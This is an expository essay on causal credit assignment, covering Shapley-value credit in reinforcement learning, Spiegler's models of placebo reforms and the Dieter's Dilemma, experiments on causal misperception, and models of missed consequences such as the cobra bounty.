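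Suppose an agent chooses every action at random and rewards are not discounted. It earns 0.5 on average on the skill branch, because it picks the right last action half the time, and 0.5 on the luck branch. The starting state is therefore also worth 0.5, and choosing either branch has an advantage of zero. On the skill branch, the right last action has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the wrong one has −0.5. On the luck branch, both last actions have an advantage of zero.

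These figures are correct for an agent that will keep acting at random, but an agent that learned the right last action would earn 1 on the skill branch and still only 0.5 on the luck branch. Half of the random agent's wins come from each branch, so learning that it has won does not change the probability of either branch. Methods that grade an action by how much more probable it looks once the outcome is known would therefore treat the two branches alike.

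Li and colleagues instead start from a particular run and ask how the reward would have changed if the agent had chosen differently. They replace some of its actions with fresh choices from a baseline policy, and keep the chance events of the original run wherever the altered run still matches it. The effect of replacing one action can depend on whether another has already been replaced. They therefore use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, which averages each action's contribution over every order in which the actions could be replaced. In symbols, if f(Z) is the observed reward minus the expected reward after replacing the set of actions Z, the credit for action t out of T actions is

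φ_t = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z with t) − f(Z)], summed over the sets Z that leave out t.

Only two actions matter in the skill-or-luck task, so there are only two orders to consider. In the example run, the agent chose the skill branch and then the right last action. The baseline is the random policy.

1. Replace the last action first. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Replacing the first action as well leaves it at 0.5, because both branches are worth 0.5 to a random agent. In this order the last action contributes 0.5 and the first contributes nothing.
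2. Replace the first action first. Half the time the fresh choice is the skill branch again, and the reward is still 1. The other half leads to the coin and an expected reward of 0.5, so the average is 0.75. Replacing the last action as well lowers this to 0.5. In this order each action contributes 0.25.

The first action therefore gets (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 and the last gets (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. The same method gives the other rows of the table, provided that the coin lands before the last action, so changing only that action doesn't change the coin's result.

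| Run | Reward | Advantage: first, last | Shapley credit: first, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, right last action | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.375 |
| Skill, wrong last action | 0 | 0, −0.5 | −0.125, −0.375 |
| Luck, coin wins | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0 |
| Luck, coin loses | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, 0 |

Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs gives the first action more credit in a successful skill run than in a luck run. The values in the table support this if we average over the coin toss, since choosing skill then gets 0.125 and choosing luck gets zero. But in a single winning run, choosing luck gets 0.25, twice as much as choosing skill. This is because the method credits the decision to toss the coin, although it never credits the idle last action for the result.

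Averaging over all runs also removes the difference between the branches for the random agent. If an agent picks the right last action with probability *p*, its average Shapley credit for choosing skill is (p − 0.5)/2, which equals the advantage of that choice. This is zero for the random agent and 0.2 when *p* is 0.9. With either method, the average credit favors the skill branch only once the agent picks the right last action more than half the time.

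### Four requirements and a noisy test

Li and colleagues set out four requirements for assigning credit causally:

- *Causal admissibility.* An action that did not affect the outcome gets no credit.
- *Causal power.* An action that did affect it gets some credit, positive or negative.
- *Causal normality.* If two actions have equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable under the baseline gets more credit. An action the agent would have taken anyway gets less.
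- *Causal effect scaling.* With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They offer a proof that Shapley credit meets all four, but causal power needs a qualification. Suppose the coin on the luck branch wins 75 per cent of the time. In the successful skill run, the first action now contributes −0.125 in one order and 0.125 in the other, so its credit is zero, even though the choice of branch affects the reward. The proof relies on at least one contribution being non-zero, but contributions can cancel, just as the two routes from birth control pills to thrombosis can.

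Shapley credit is most useful when chance strongly affects the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a coin adds either 0 or 100 to the reward, and the agent's action adds either 0 or 1. The coin gives the reward a standard deviation of 50, so an agent that compared average rewards would need about 20,000 trials of each action before the difference of 1 was twice its standard error. If it could replay a single trial with the other action and the same coin toss, it would see the difference at once.

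To test whether this helps an agent learn, Li and colleagues trained agents on a 100-step version of the skill-or-luck task in which only the first and last decisions could matter. They compared their method with two standard learning algorithms and eight earlier methods of assigning credit, with 50 runs in each condition. Without added noise, several of the other methods did as well or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the rewards, their method succeeded more often than any other, and both standard algorithms failed.

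In another test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, and at any point it could end the run by taking a small immediate reward. Each agent started with a record of one successful run. The new method, combined with a scheme for revisiting the most important parts of earlier runs, was the only one that worked on chains longer than ten steps. It needed fewer runs than the other methods but not fewer total simulated steps, because it made 16 altered copies of every run.

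These were small artificial tasks, and the method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try something else. The woman cannot have last week's cold again without the tea. She can imagine it, but the imagined result will come from her own causal model, which may be wrong.

### Better than what?

The credit an action gets also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The best route takes 13 steps. If the baseline is an agent that moves at random, the steps get nearly equal credit until the door is open, because an error at any of them would probably have prevented success. Credit then tapers off, since even a random agent sometimes reaches the goal from there.

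The researchers then kept the run and the rules of the grid the same but switched to a baseline that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. This baseline would take the right steps after the door anyway, so those steps get almost no credit. The credit goes to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the steps in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

An actual effect is a difference, so it involves a comparison. When the choice is tea or no tea, the alternative is obvious. When an agent has seven possible actions at each step, as in the grid, someone has to choose which of the other six to compare with. During training, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline. This suits learning because it measures whether an action was better than what the agent usually does. But an agent that has learned to open the door every time gets no credit for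 opening it, because its policy would choose the same action again. Reading that zero as a causal belief would lead to the wrong conclusion that opening the door doesn't matter.

### Credit for the latest reform

Voters and patients have no simulator, and they often judge other people's actions rather than their own. *Placebo Reforms* (Spiegler, 2011) studies what happens when observers attribute every change to the most recent intervention. For example, a new chief of police must decide whether to reorganise the force, knowing the public will judge her by how crime changes afterwards.

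In the model, a series of policy makers each get one chance to act. If a policy maker intervenes, the public credits her with every change from then until somebody else intervenes. If she does nothing, the public gives her neither credit nor blame, and whatever happens counts for or against an earlier or later reformer. A placebo reform is an intervention that has no effect but lets the policy maker take advantage of this rule.

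Let *x* be a measure of public safety that follows a steady upward trend of μ a year, plus a temporary shock ε that is different each year. After a bad year, safety will probably improve whether or not the chief acts, as landings improve after a very rough one. Spiegler shows that she will intervene if the current shock is below a cutoff ε*, given by

μ − δR(ε*) = (1 − δ)ε*.

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her later reputation, and R(ε*) is the average amount by which a shock falls short of the cutoff, counting shocks above it as zero. The R term appears because her successors will also act in bad years. When one does, the public stops crediting her with later changes, at a time when safety is unusually low.

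Suppose that μ is 1, δ is 0.9 and shocks are uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The cutoff is then about −2.5, so chiefs intervene in about 37 per cent of years. A chief who acts after a shock of −8 can expect the public to credit her with an improvement of about 5.5 points, even if her reform does nothing. If she knew that nobody would act after her, the term with R would disappear and the cutoff would be 1/0.1 = 10, so she would intervene whatever the shock, to claim credit for the upward trend. Expecting successors makes chiefs intervene less often, and only in bad years. It also leads them to prefer reforms with less variable results, because large fluctuations make it more likely that a successor will take over at a very low point.

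The lack of credit for inaction matters in medicine too. *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) quotes the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo on patients who get better after a shot of antibiotics for an illness that would have passed anyway. The patients wrongly credit the antibiotics. If they recover after the doctor does nothing, they correctly conclude that the doctor was not responsible, so a doctor who wants their approval has a reason to prescribe.

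Spiegler assumes the rule by which the public assigns credit and doesn't test it. Real voters can depart from it by blaming a government for doing nothing. In the model, the rule makes useless reforms look good. The policy makers understand exactly what their actions do, but choose them with the public's false causal beliefs in mind. Because they act mainly in bad years, recoveries tend to follow their actions and seem to confirm those beliefs.

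### Assigning credit with a model or without one

A public that knew about the trend and the temporary shocks could subtract the effects of both before judging the chief. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that credit is usually assigned using a model in this way. When a company's profits fall, its managers can check whether sales have dropped or costs have risen, trace the problem to a part of the production line, and ignore losses caused by a general recession, instead of blaming every employee equally. But if they have the wrong idea of how the company works, they will dismiss the wrong people.

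An agent can instead assign credit without a model. Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, can credit a reward to every action that came before it. Demski compares this to giving a chief executive a fixed share of the profits without asking whether she earned them. Useless actions get credit too, but they precede bad results as often as good ones, so the errors cancel in the long run.

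The errors can take a very long time to cancel. Suppose the woman looks back on ten of her five-day colds. She had recovered by Friday in half of them, and she drank tea on Tuesday in five of the ten. About one time in ten, chance alone will make her recovery rate at least 60 percentage points higher with Tuesday's tea, and chance could also mislead her about any of the three other evenings. For the errors to cancel, she also has to face the same situation repeatedly. Programs usually get this repetition by learning in separate episodes, such as games of chess, but Demski points out that an animal cannot divide its life into unrelated episodes.

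Passing credit back along a chain of actions can still reward actions that did not help. In the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, a program consisted of many small rules that activated one another. Rules that produced good results received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. Some rules accumulated a lot of credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves, because credit was passed back according to the order of events, which could not distinguish a rule that helped from one that merely came first.

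An agent that uses a model to assign credit will credit the wrong action when the model is wrong, but assigning credit without a model is slow and coarse. Demski sees two opposite ways to resolve this and is not fully satisfied with either.

One approach is to use a model but keep model-free learning as a backstop. The agent gives up the model, however true it seems, if relying on it keeps leading to losses. This limits the damage from a wrong model, but an agent can also lose with a correct one, through bad luck or because its circumstances are getting worse. Demski describes a learning system designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that undoes its recent changes whenever its average reward falls below its lifetime average. If rewards decline steadily whatever the system does, it cannot learn anything, because every change seems to have made things worse.

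The other is to assign credit only through the model, and to revise the model only according to how well it predicts. The agent's successes and failures then affect its choices but never directly change its beliefs. One reason to do this is that predictions are easier to correct than actions. An agent that expected rain and sees sunshine knows which way to adjust its forecast. But if it took one road and arrived late, it does not know how long the other road would have taken.

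The drawback is that practical needs can't guide what the agent learns. It has limited time and computing power and should use them to predict things that matter, but if it lets usefulness influence its beliefs, it risks the kind of corruption that ruined Holland's payments. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee correct credit either, since the woman could forecast her recoveries fairly well from her tea drinking and still be wrong about whether the tea caused them.

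## Wrong causal models that fit the data

More data will usually correct an agent misled by chance. But an agent that interprets the data with a wrong causal graph can count a million cases without error and still believe in a false causal link. The Dieter's Dilemma, from Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016), is a simple example.

### The Dieter's Dilemma

A man decides each day whether to take a dietary supplement. He is healthy on half of all days, whether or not he takes it. The supplement does affect a chemical marker in his blood, which is abnormal on days when he is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement, and normal on all other days. The true causal graph is therefore Supplement → Marker ← Health. The man believes Supplement → Marker → Health, so he mistakes an effect of poor health for its cause.

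Suppose he takes the supplement on 100 days out of 400.

| | Healthy, marker normal | Unhealthy, marker normal | Unhealthy, marker abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| No supplement | 150 | 0 | 150 |

To find out what the supplement does for him, he estimates the strength of each arrow in his graph. The marker is normal on all of the days with the supplement and on half of the days without it. He is healthy on 200 of the 250 days with a normal marker, or 80 per cent, and on none of the days with an abnormal one. He then combines these figures:

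With the supplement: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.8

Without it: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

He concludes that the supplement raises his chance of being healthy by 40 percentage points. The actual effect is zero, since he is healthy on 50 of the 100 days with it and 150 of the 300 days without it.

Every number he used is a true frequency, and a larger sample would give him the same numbers. His mistake is in the formula that his graph tells him to use:

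P_G(health | supplement) = Σ P(marker | supplement) × P(health | marker), summed over the two values of the marker.

The subscript G marks a probability estimated by fitting his graph to the data. The last term should be P(health | marker, supplement), because the supplement makes the marker normal whether or not he is healthy. Without the supplement, a normal marker shows that he is healthy.

Now let α be the share of days on which he takes the supplement. He is healthy with a normal marker on half of all days, and unhealthy with a normal marker on a share 0.5α. So the probability that he is healthy, given a normal marker, is

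0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5α) = 1 / (1 + α).

The supplement raises the chance of a normal marker from 0.5 to 1, so its perceived benefit is

(1 − 0.5) × 1 / (1 + α) = 1 / (2(1 + α)).

### A benefit that shrinks with use

The perceived benefit depends on how often the man takes the supplement, although it has the same effect on his blood every time. If he hardly ever takes it, a normal marker nearly always goes with good health, and the supplement seems to raise his chance of good health by almost 50 percentage points. The more often he takes it, the more unhealthy days with normal markers appear in his data, so the marker seems to matter less for health and the perceived benefit falls towards 25 points.

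Suppose a healthy day is worth 1 to him and the supplement costs him 0.4. If he never takes it, he will think it worth 0.5 and start. If he always takes it, he will think it worth only 0.25 and stop. An ordinary decision-maker compares the expected payoffs of two actions and picks the larger, but this man's expected payoffs depend on how often he takes the supplement.

Spiegler therefore looks for a personal equilibrium, a pattern of choice that produces data which, read through the agent's causal graph, justify that same pattern. Formally, every action that the agent sometimes takes must maximise expected utility according to the fitted graph. If the man takes the supplement on some days and not on others, he must think that both choices are equally good. The perceived benefit must then equal the cost *k*:

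1 / (2(1 + α)) = k, which gives α = (1 − 2k) / 2k.

This equilibrium exists for costs between 0.25 and 0.5. When the cost is 0.4, he takes the supplement a quarter of the time, as in the table. He gains nothing from it, so his average payoff is 0.4 a day instead of the 0.5 he would get by never taking it.

Within this range, he loses more on average when the supplement is cheaper. His average loss is *k* × α, which equals (1 − 2*k*)/2. Cutting the cost from 0.4 to 0.3 doubles the loss from 0.1 to 0.2 because he takes the supplement more often, two-thirds of the time.

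The definition must also cover a man who takes the supplement every day, since he would never see an abnormal marker and could not estimate what one means for his health. In a 2014 version of the paper, Spiegler handles this by assuming that the agent occasionally slips and takes the other action, and then letting the slips become ever rarer. Ambuehl and colleagues say that somebody who always takes the supplement will see no correlation between marker and disease and conclude that the supplement doesn't work. With rare slips, however, every abnormal marker still comes with poor health, so the perceived benefit stays at 0.25 or more. If the supplement cost only 0.1, the man would go on taking it indefinitely.

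The 2014 version also applies these graphs to fiscal policy. A government chooses between expansion and austerity. Growth is high half the time under either policy, and public debt is high only when the government expands and growth is low. The government likes spending on social programmes, so it would always expand if it understood that its choice doesn't affect growth. But it wrongly believes that debt causes low growth. Austerity corresponds to the supplement, and high debt to the abnormal marker. By the same arithmetic, a government that values expansion at 0.4 and high growth at 1 will choose austerity a quarter of the time.

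### Comparing takers with non-takers

One objection is that the man could compare the days he took the supplement with the days he didn't. He has plenty of both, and he was healthy on half the days in each group. Spiegler agrees that a man whose graph was simply Supplement → Health would learn the truth from enough data.

The man would also correct his mistake if he added an arrow from the supplement to health, to allow for a possible direct effect. He would then estimate his chance of good health separately for each combination of supplement and marker. Combining those estimates gives 50 per cent with the supplement and 50 per cent without it, even though the arrow between marker and health still points the wrong way. The false link between supplement and health therefore depends on his certainty that the supplement can affect his health only through the marker.

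Spiegler offers two replies to the objection. First, a causal model draws an agent's attention to some correlations and away from others. The man believes that the supplement works through his blood, so he studies his blood. Second, data on the supplement and health together may be hard to obtain, so the agent uses the marker as a substitute.

Spiegler notes in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* that people have to make many different forecasts. Estimating a few relationships once and deriving the others from them takes less effort than measuring the relevant relationship directly for each forecast.

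The reply about attention is hard to accept for a man who keeps a daily diary of all three variables. The reply about missing data is more convincing, especially when an outcome takes years to appear. For example, one trial might show that a supplement normalises a marker, while a separate survey records patients' markers and health but not their supplement use. Nobody would then have the data to fill in the table above, and a reader who combined the two studies would make the dieter's mistake.

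Medical researchers do rely on such substitutes. In an example from Ambuehl and colleagues, researchers studying salt and longevity may measure blood pressure because they cannot wait for their subjects to die. Ambuehl and colleagues report a calculation by Eliaz and colleagues (2020) of how badly this can mislead when the variables are jointly normal. Suppose that salt and longevity are unrelated, but that blood pressure has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. A researcher who believes in the chain Salt → Blood pressure → Longevity will multiply the two correlations and infer a correlation of 0.5 between salt and longevity. That is the largest error possible with one intermediate variable. A researcher free to pick many intermediate variables could bring the inferred correlation as close to 1 as he liked.

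The model also assumes that the agent never tests his graph. Ambuehl and colleagues describe the dieter as following it dogmatically. His graph implies that, among days with a normal marker, the supplement makes no difference to health. The table contradicts this, since he is healthy on half of those days if he took the supplement and on all of them if he did not.

The dieter can refute his false link by examining his variables together, since he already has all the ones he needs. The woman who credits her tea with curing her colds would find it harder to refute her graph, because Tea → Recovery fits any record that contains only tea and recovery.

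### Forecasts that are right on average

The dieter's forecast is wrong every day, although his average forecast is correct. He takes the supplement on a quarter of days, and expects an 80 per cent chance of health on those days and 40 per cent on the others. His average forecast is therefore 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 per cent, which is how often he is healthy.

Economists care about average forecasts because some policies work only if people's forecasts usually err in the same direction. Spiegler proves that an agent's average forecasts are correct for every possible set of long-run data if and only if its causal graph is perfect, meaning that any two variables shown as direct causes of a third are also joined by an arrow.

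The dieter's graph, Supplement → Marker → Health, is perfect because no variable has two direct causes. The true graph, Supplement → Marker ← Health, is not perfect, because the marker has two direct causes with no arrow between them. Whether a graph is perfect therefore doesn't depend on whether it is true. An agent with the true graph will forecast correctly in the world it describes, but could make biased forecasts with the same graph in a world where the two causes were correlated.

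The proof that perfect graphs are safe is short. Fitting Supplement → Marker → Health to data gives the same probabilities as fitting Health → Marker → Supplement. In this second graph health has no causes, so the agent takes its frequency straight from the data. The fitted probability of health, P_G(health), must therefore equal the true one. The same holds for the frequency of the supplement, so averaging the agent's forecasts gives

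Σ P(supplement) × P_G(health | supplement) = P_G(health) = P(health), summed over taking and not taking the supplement.

In any perfect graph, one can turn the arrows round in this way to put any chosen variable first.

A 2016 version of the paper gives an example with an imperfect graph, in which a central bank can stimulate the economy. Inflation is high 80 per cent of the time after a stimulus and never high without one. Firms see what the bank does and forecast inflation. Apart from a small amount of noise, output rises only when inflation is higher than firms expected. But firms believe the causal graph is Stimulus → Inflation ← Output, with no arrow between stimulus and output.

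Suppose the bank stimulates at random half the time. Output and inflation are then high in the same 40 per cent of periods. Output is high in 80 per cent of the periods with a stimulus, but firms think output does not depend on the stimulus, so in those periods they forecast high inflation with the overall probability of 40 per cent. When there is no stimulus, they correctly forecast no high inflation. Their forecast averages 20 per cent, but inflation is high 40 per cent of the time. By surprising firms, the bank raises average output by 0.2, on a scale where low inflation is 0 and high inflation is 1. If the firms added an arrow from stimulus to output, their graph would be perfect and the bias would disappear.

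The dieter's choice depends on the difference between the two forecasts, 80 and 40 per cent. That difference should be zero, so correct averages do not help him.

### An error that the agent's own action cancels

An agent's actions can also make a false belief harmless. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, shows this with another example about inflation. Let θ be the growth of the money supply, which firms observe, and let *a* be their forecast of inflation. Inflation *x* and employment *y* follow the equations

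x := θ + ε

y := x − λa + η

where ε and η are independent noise terms with a mean of zero. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which expecting inflation cancels its effect on employment. The firms get the arrow between inflation and employment backwards. They think that employment is an independent cause of inflation.

The best forecast is *a* = θ. Spiegler shows that the firms will instead choose

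a = θ / (1 + τ(1 − λ)),

where τ is the variance of ε divided by the variance of η. If τ is 1 and their forecasts have no effect on employment (λ = 0), they predict only half of the inflation that money growth will cause. This is because employment rises with money growth, but the firms, who think the two are unrelated, expect it to be at its usual level.

If λ is 1, the same firms with the same wrong graph forecast perfectly. When they set *a* equal to θ, employment becomes θ + ε − θ + η, or ε + η, which is unrelated to money growth, so their forecast makes their false assumption true. Spiegler compares the first case to a spectator and the second to an actor, and concludes that reversing cause and effect may sometimes do less harm to decision-makers than to the scientists who study them.

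The protection is not general, since the dieter also acts and still wastes his money. It depends on whether the agent's actions happen to remove the correlation that its graph ignores. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2023) studies agents who adjust for the wrong variables and finds that the feedback from choices to data can greatly reduce the harm from this error. This happens when the agents adjust for different sets of variables and, of any two sets, one contains the other.

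### Settling on the least bad model

Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016) gives a more general account of wrong models, which need not be causal graphs. The agent starts with a set of models, none of which needs to be true, and uses Bayes' rule to learn which fits best. In equilibrium, it chooses the best action according to the models that best fit the data its own actions produce.

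"Closest" means having the smallest relative entropy. If P(y) is the true probability of an outcome *y* and Q(y) is the probability according to a model, the relative entropy is

Σ P(y) × log[P(y) / Q(y)], summed over the possible outcomes.

It is zero if the model is exactly right and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

Suppose a man considers only two models of a useless supplement. The strong model predicts that he will be healthy on 80 per cent of days with it and 50 per cent without it, and the weak model predicts 60 and 40 per cent. The truth is 50 per cent either way. The relative entropy for the strong model is 0.223 on days with the supplement and zero on days without it, while for the weak model it is 0.020 on all days. If he takes the supplement on a share α of days, the strong model's average is 0.223α. The strong model therefore fits better than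 the weak one if he takes the supplement on fewer than about 9 per cent of days, and worse if he takes it more often.

If the supplement costs 0.15, taking it is worthwhile under both models. He takes it every day, settles on the weak model and continues to believe in a benefit of 20 percentage points. He is healthy less often than this model predicts, but the strong model's predictions are even less accurate, and he considers no other model.

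If it costs 0.25, taking it is worthwhile only under the strong model. When he rarely takes it, the strong model fits better, so he starts taking it more often. When he often takes it, the other model fits better, so he stops. In equilibrium, he takes it on about 9 per cent of days, and the two models fit equally well. He must then give each model half of his confidence so that the expected benefit equals the cost of 0.25.

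Personal equilibrium is a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium, as Ambuehl and colleagues note. The dieter's graph represents the set of all probability distributions in which the supplement affects health only through the marker. Spiegler points out that if the dieter learned by Bayes' rule within this set, he would end with the same beliefs as he gets by estimating each arrow. Berk–Nash equilibrium also covers an agent whose arrows are all correct but who holds a fixed, wrong belief about the size of an effect.

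### Experiments on learning with a wrong graph

These theories assume that people estimate each arrow correctly, but experiments suggest that many do not. In a 2025 study described by Ambuehl and colleagues, Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang compared the effects participants reported with the effects in the data they had seen. All the variables had two values, and many participants perceived effects only a quarter as large as the real ones. In Rehder (2025), where variables could take many values, the average estimates did not differ significantly from the truth, although individuals varied a great deal.

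Underestimating effects in this way would also weaken false links. If the dieter reduced every effect to a quarter of its estimated size, the supplement would never seem worth more than 0.125, and he would not buy it at 0.4.

Other researchers have asked whether people interpret the same data differently when they hear a different causal story. *Causal Narratives* gives the example of a parent who hears that social media makes teenagers depressed. Suppose depression in fact leads teenagers to use social media. The graph is then Ban → Social media ← Depression, and a ban would not reduce depression. A parent who accepts the story believes the graph is Ban → Social media → Depression, so the correlation between social media and depression seems to justify a ban. These two graphs have the same structure as the two in the Dieter's Dilemma.

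Kendall and Charles (2022) tested such stories. Participants saw a table of cases with three two-valued variables, the first of which was an action. The experimenters gave them interpretations that suggested either a chain from the action through the middle variable to the outcome, or a graph in which the action and outcome both caused the middle variable. The interpretations influenced participants' choices. However, each interpretation ended with advice, such as choosing the action more often than not, and Ambuehl and colleagues report that this advice had similar effects without any explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether participants changed their causal models or just followed the advice.

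Barron and Fries (2023) gave participants ten data points and a claim about when the process behind them had changed. The claim affected participants' predictions even when they knew that the person making it had an incentive to mislead them.

Ambuehl and Huang also tested the Dieter's Dilemma. They proved that, of all the graphs a participant could fit to the data, only the chain from action to marker to outcome can justify the belief that the action affects the outcome. Anyone who used this graph would also have to believe that the action makes no difference once the marker is fixed, but participants' beliefs did not follow this pattern. The researchers then allowed for participants who were unsure which graph was right and averaged over several. The beliefs also violated the restrictions that this theory implies.

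In the last test, which concerned behaviour, the researchers changed the probabilities so that, in personal equilibrium, people would take the action more often, or so that there would be more than one equilibrium. Participants' choices moved in the predicted directions, but much less than predicted. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people choose somewhat at random.

Participants may have failed the first test because people rarely treat a causal graph as complete. Rehder (2014) asked people to assume that three variables formed a chain. Even when he fixed the middle variable, they thought the last one more likely if the first was present. Park and Sloman (2013) found that such judgments depend on how people think the causes work. In one of their examples, strong sunlight in Africa leads people to wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. If living in Africa is the only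 thing that connects the two, learning that someone there does not wear long sleeves should not change the chance that they wear sunglasses. But across examples in which the two effects came about in the same way, participants lowered their estimates for one effect from 75.8 to 66.5 when they learned that the other was absent. When the effects came about in different ways, for instance because the sleeves protected against malaria, the estimates fell only from 75.1 to 72.0.

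Someone who lives in a sunny place but doesn't bother with long sleeves may also skip sunglasses, so these participants may have been reasoning sensibly with a richer graph than the one they had heard. A participant in the Dieter's Dilemma might believe that the supplement works mainly through the marker but perhaps in other ways too, which adds an arrow to the graph. With unlimited data, including that arrow would correct the mistake. The participants had limited data and did not estimate effects accurately, so they could allow for the arrow and still believe in a false link.

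*Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) describes another source of error. A person may have the right graph but follow its implications for only a few steps. For example, a bidder may know that rivals bid low when they think an object is worth little, but fail to infer that if she wins with a low bid, her rivals probably think the object is worth little.

People can sometimes tell which of two graphs fits the data if an experimenter asks them to choose. In a 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants could earn more by picking the causal model consistent with a large data set. About two-thirds consistently succeeded when they had to realise that fixing the middle variable in a chain blocks the effect of the first on the last. The dieter would need to know this to refute his graph. But when participants had to choose what to do, Ambuehl and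 Thysen found in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* that only some mainly checked how well each interpretation fitted the data. Others followed the interpretation that promised the most, and still others chose cautiously.

In *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, Ambuehl and Huang (May 2026) registered a plan for further tests with 1,080 participants. Each participant will make repeated choices in settings that include reversed cause and effect. The researchers will look mainly at the last 30 of 80 rounds, when participants have had time to learn. They will also compare settings with more and less noise. In the Dieter's Dilemma, a less reliable marker of disease should make the supplement seem less effective and so lead people to take it less often.

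## Consequences missing from the agent's model

The man who took the supplement had every variable he needed in his causal graph but drew one arrow the wrong way. An agent can also leave out a variable. Suppose the woman's herbal tea contains liquorice, which can raise blood pressure in people who consume a lot of it. If she drinks the tea every day all winter and doesn't connect it with the resulting rise in her blood pressure, the rise is a missed consequence.

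She could miss the tea's effect on her blood pressure in three ways. She may never have considered that tea could affect blood pressure, so her model has no variable for it. She may know that some teas raise blood pressure, and even own a monitor, but never use it. Or she may measure her blood pressure regularly but blame her job for the rise, because it comes many weeks after she started drinking the tea.

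If her blood pressure monitor is in a drawer, she only has to take it out. If she wrongly blames her job, a diary with dates might help her see the mistake. Neither remedy helps much if she has never thought of blood pressure, because she would not know what to measure or write down.

### Merton's sources of the unanticipated

The American sociologist Robert Merton asked in a 1936 article why purposeful actions have results that nobody anticipated. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists six sources of such results from the article. Other readers count five, because they treat complexity as part of ignorance.

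- *Ignorance.* The agent does not know enough to foresee the result.
- *Complexity.* So many forces interact that nobody could trace all the results in the time available.
- *Error.* The agent misjudges the situation, for instance by assuming that whatever worked last time will work again.
- *Imperious immediacy of interest.* The agent wants the immediate result so badly that it does not consider what else will follow.
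- *Basic values.* The agent acts because its values seem to demand it, whatever the results. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of work and thrift, which makes believers rich and so tempts them away from thrift.
- *Public prediction.* A forecast changes what people do. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing poverty had encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent the poverty.

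Merton wrote about unanticipated consequences, which differ from unintended ones. Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car when he burned down his garage, but the loss of the car was a missed consequence only if he failed to foresee it.

More information would not always help Merton's agents. A governor desperate to get rid of snakes, or convinced that duty requires it, might ignore a warning about breeders. A forecaster may know a great deal about the economy and still forget that publishing a prediction is an action with its own effects.

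### The cobra bounty in numbers

Merton's list explains why agents miss consequences, but not what they will believe once a consequence appears. Halpern and colleagues model this, using the story of the governor who paid for dead cobras. Their example has a variable for the bounty, one for whether people hunt snakes and one for whether they breed them, each worth 0 or 1. The number of snakes can be 0, 1 or 2. With the symbols replaced by words, the true equations are

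Hunting := Bounty

Breeding := Bounty

Snakes := 1 − Hunting + 2 × Breeding

Utility := −2 × Snakes − Bounty × Hunting

The last term is the cost of paying the hunters. The governor has not thought of breeding, so in his model the third equation is Snakes := 1 − Hunting.

| | Snakes he expects | Utility he expects | Actual snakes | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
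| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

The governor is certain of his model, so he sees no point in experimenting. He introduces the bounty because he expects −1 with it and −2 without it, but he gets −5. Both models predict the same outcome without a bounty, so if the bounty had looked slightly too expensive to try, he could have governed for decades without discovering his mistake.

An action in this framework consists of an intervention and a set of variables that the agent observes afterwards. The governor sets the bounty, then observes the hunting and the number of snakes, but not the breeding. Both parts of the action affect what he learns. If he had counted only the dead snakes that people brought in, the count would have kept rising as breeders delivered more, and the bounty would have seemed successful.

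### What to believe after the impossible

The governor cannot use Bayes' rule to decide what to think about the extra snakes. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each model by the probability that the model gives to the evidence, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. His model gives two snakes a probability of zero, and he gave every other model a prior probability of zero. Every product is therefore zero, so he would have to divide zero by zero.

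Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a conditional probability system, an idea that goes back to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It contains a separate probability distribution μ_F for every non-empty set F of causal models. The distribution describes what the agent will believe on learning that the true model is somewhere in F. The distributions must obey two rules:

μ_F(F) = 1

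μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) × μ_F(F′), whenever F″ is contained in F′ and F′ is contained in F.

Under the first rule, the agent accepts the evidence. The second rule gives ordinary conditional probability whenever the agent gave F′ a nonzero probability. If the agent gave F′ a probability of zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever μ_F′ is, so the agent's earlier beliefs don't constrain its new ones.

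After an observation, the agent discards every model that could not have produced it and switches to the distribution for the remaining models. It then gives more weight to the models that made the observation more likely. Suppose the governor's fallback beliefs are split equally between two theories. One is that people are breeding snakes, which would make the increase 90 per cent likely. The other is that snakes sometimes multiply for natural reasons, which would make it 10 per cent likely. After seeing the increase, he should be 90 per cent sure that people are breeding snakes.

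In the paper's version, the governor falls back on the true model and cancels the bounty. Halpern and colleagues assume this rather than derive it. They add that the fallback beliefs are an analyst's description of how the agent will react, and the agent need not have them in mind beforehand. A governor who fell back entirely on the theory of natural swings would keep paying the bounty.

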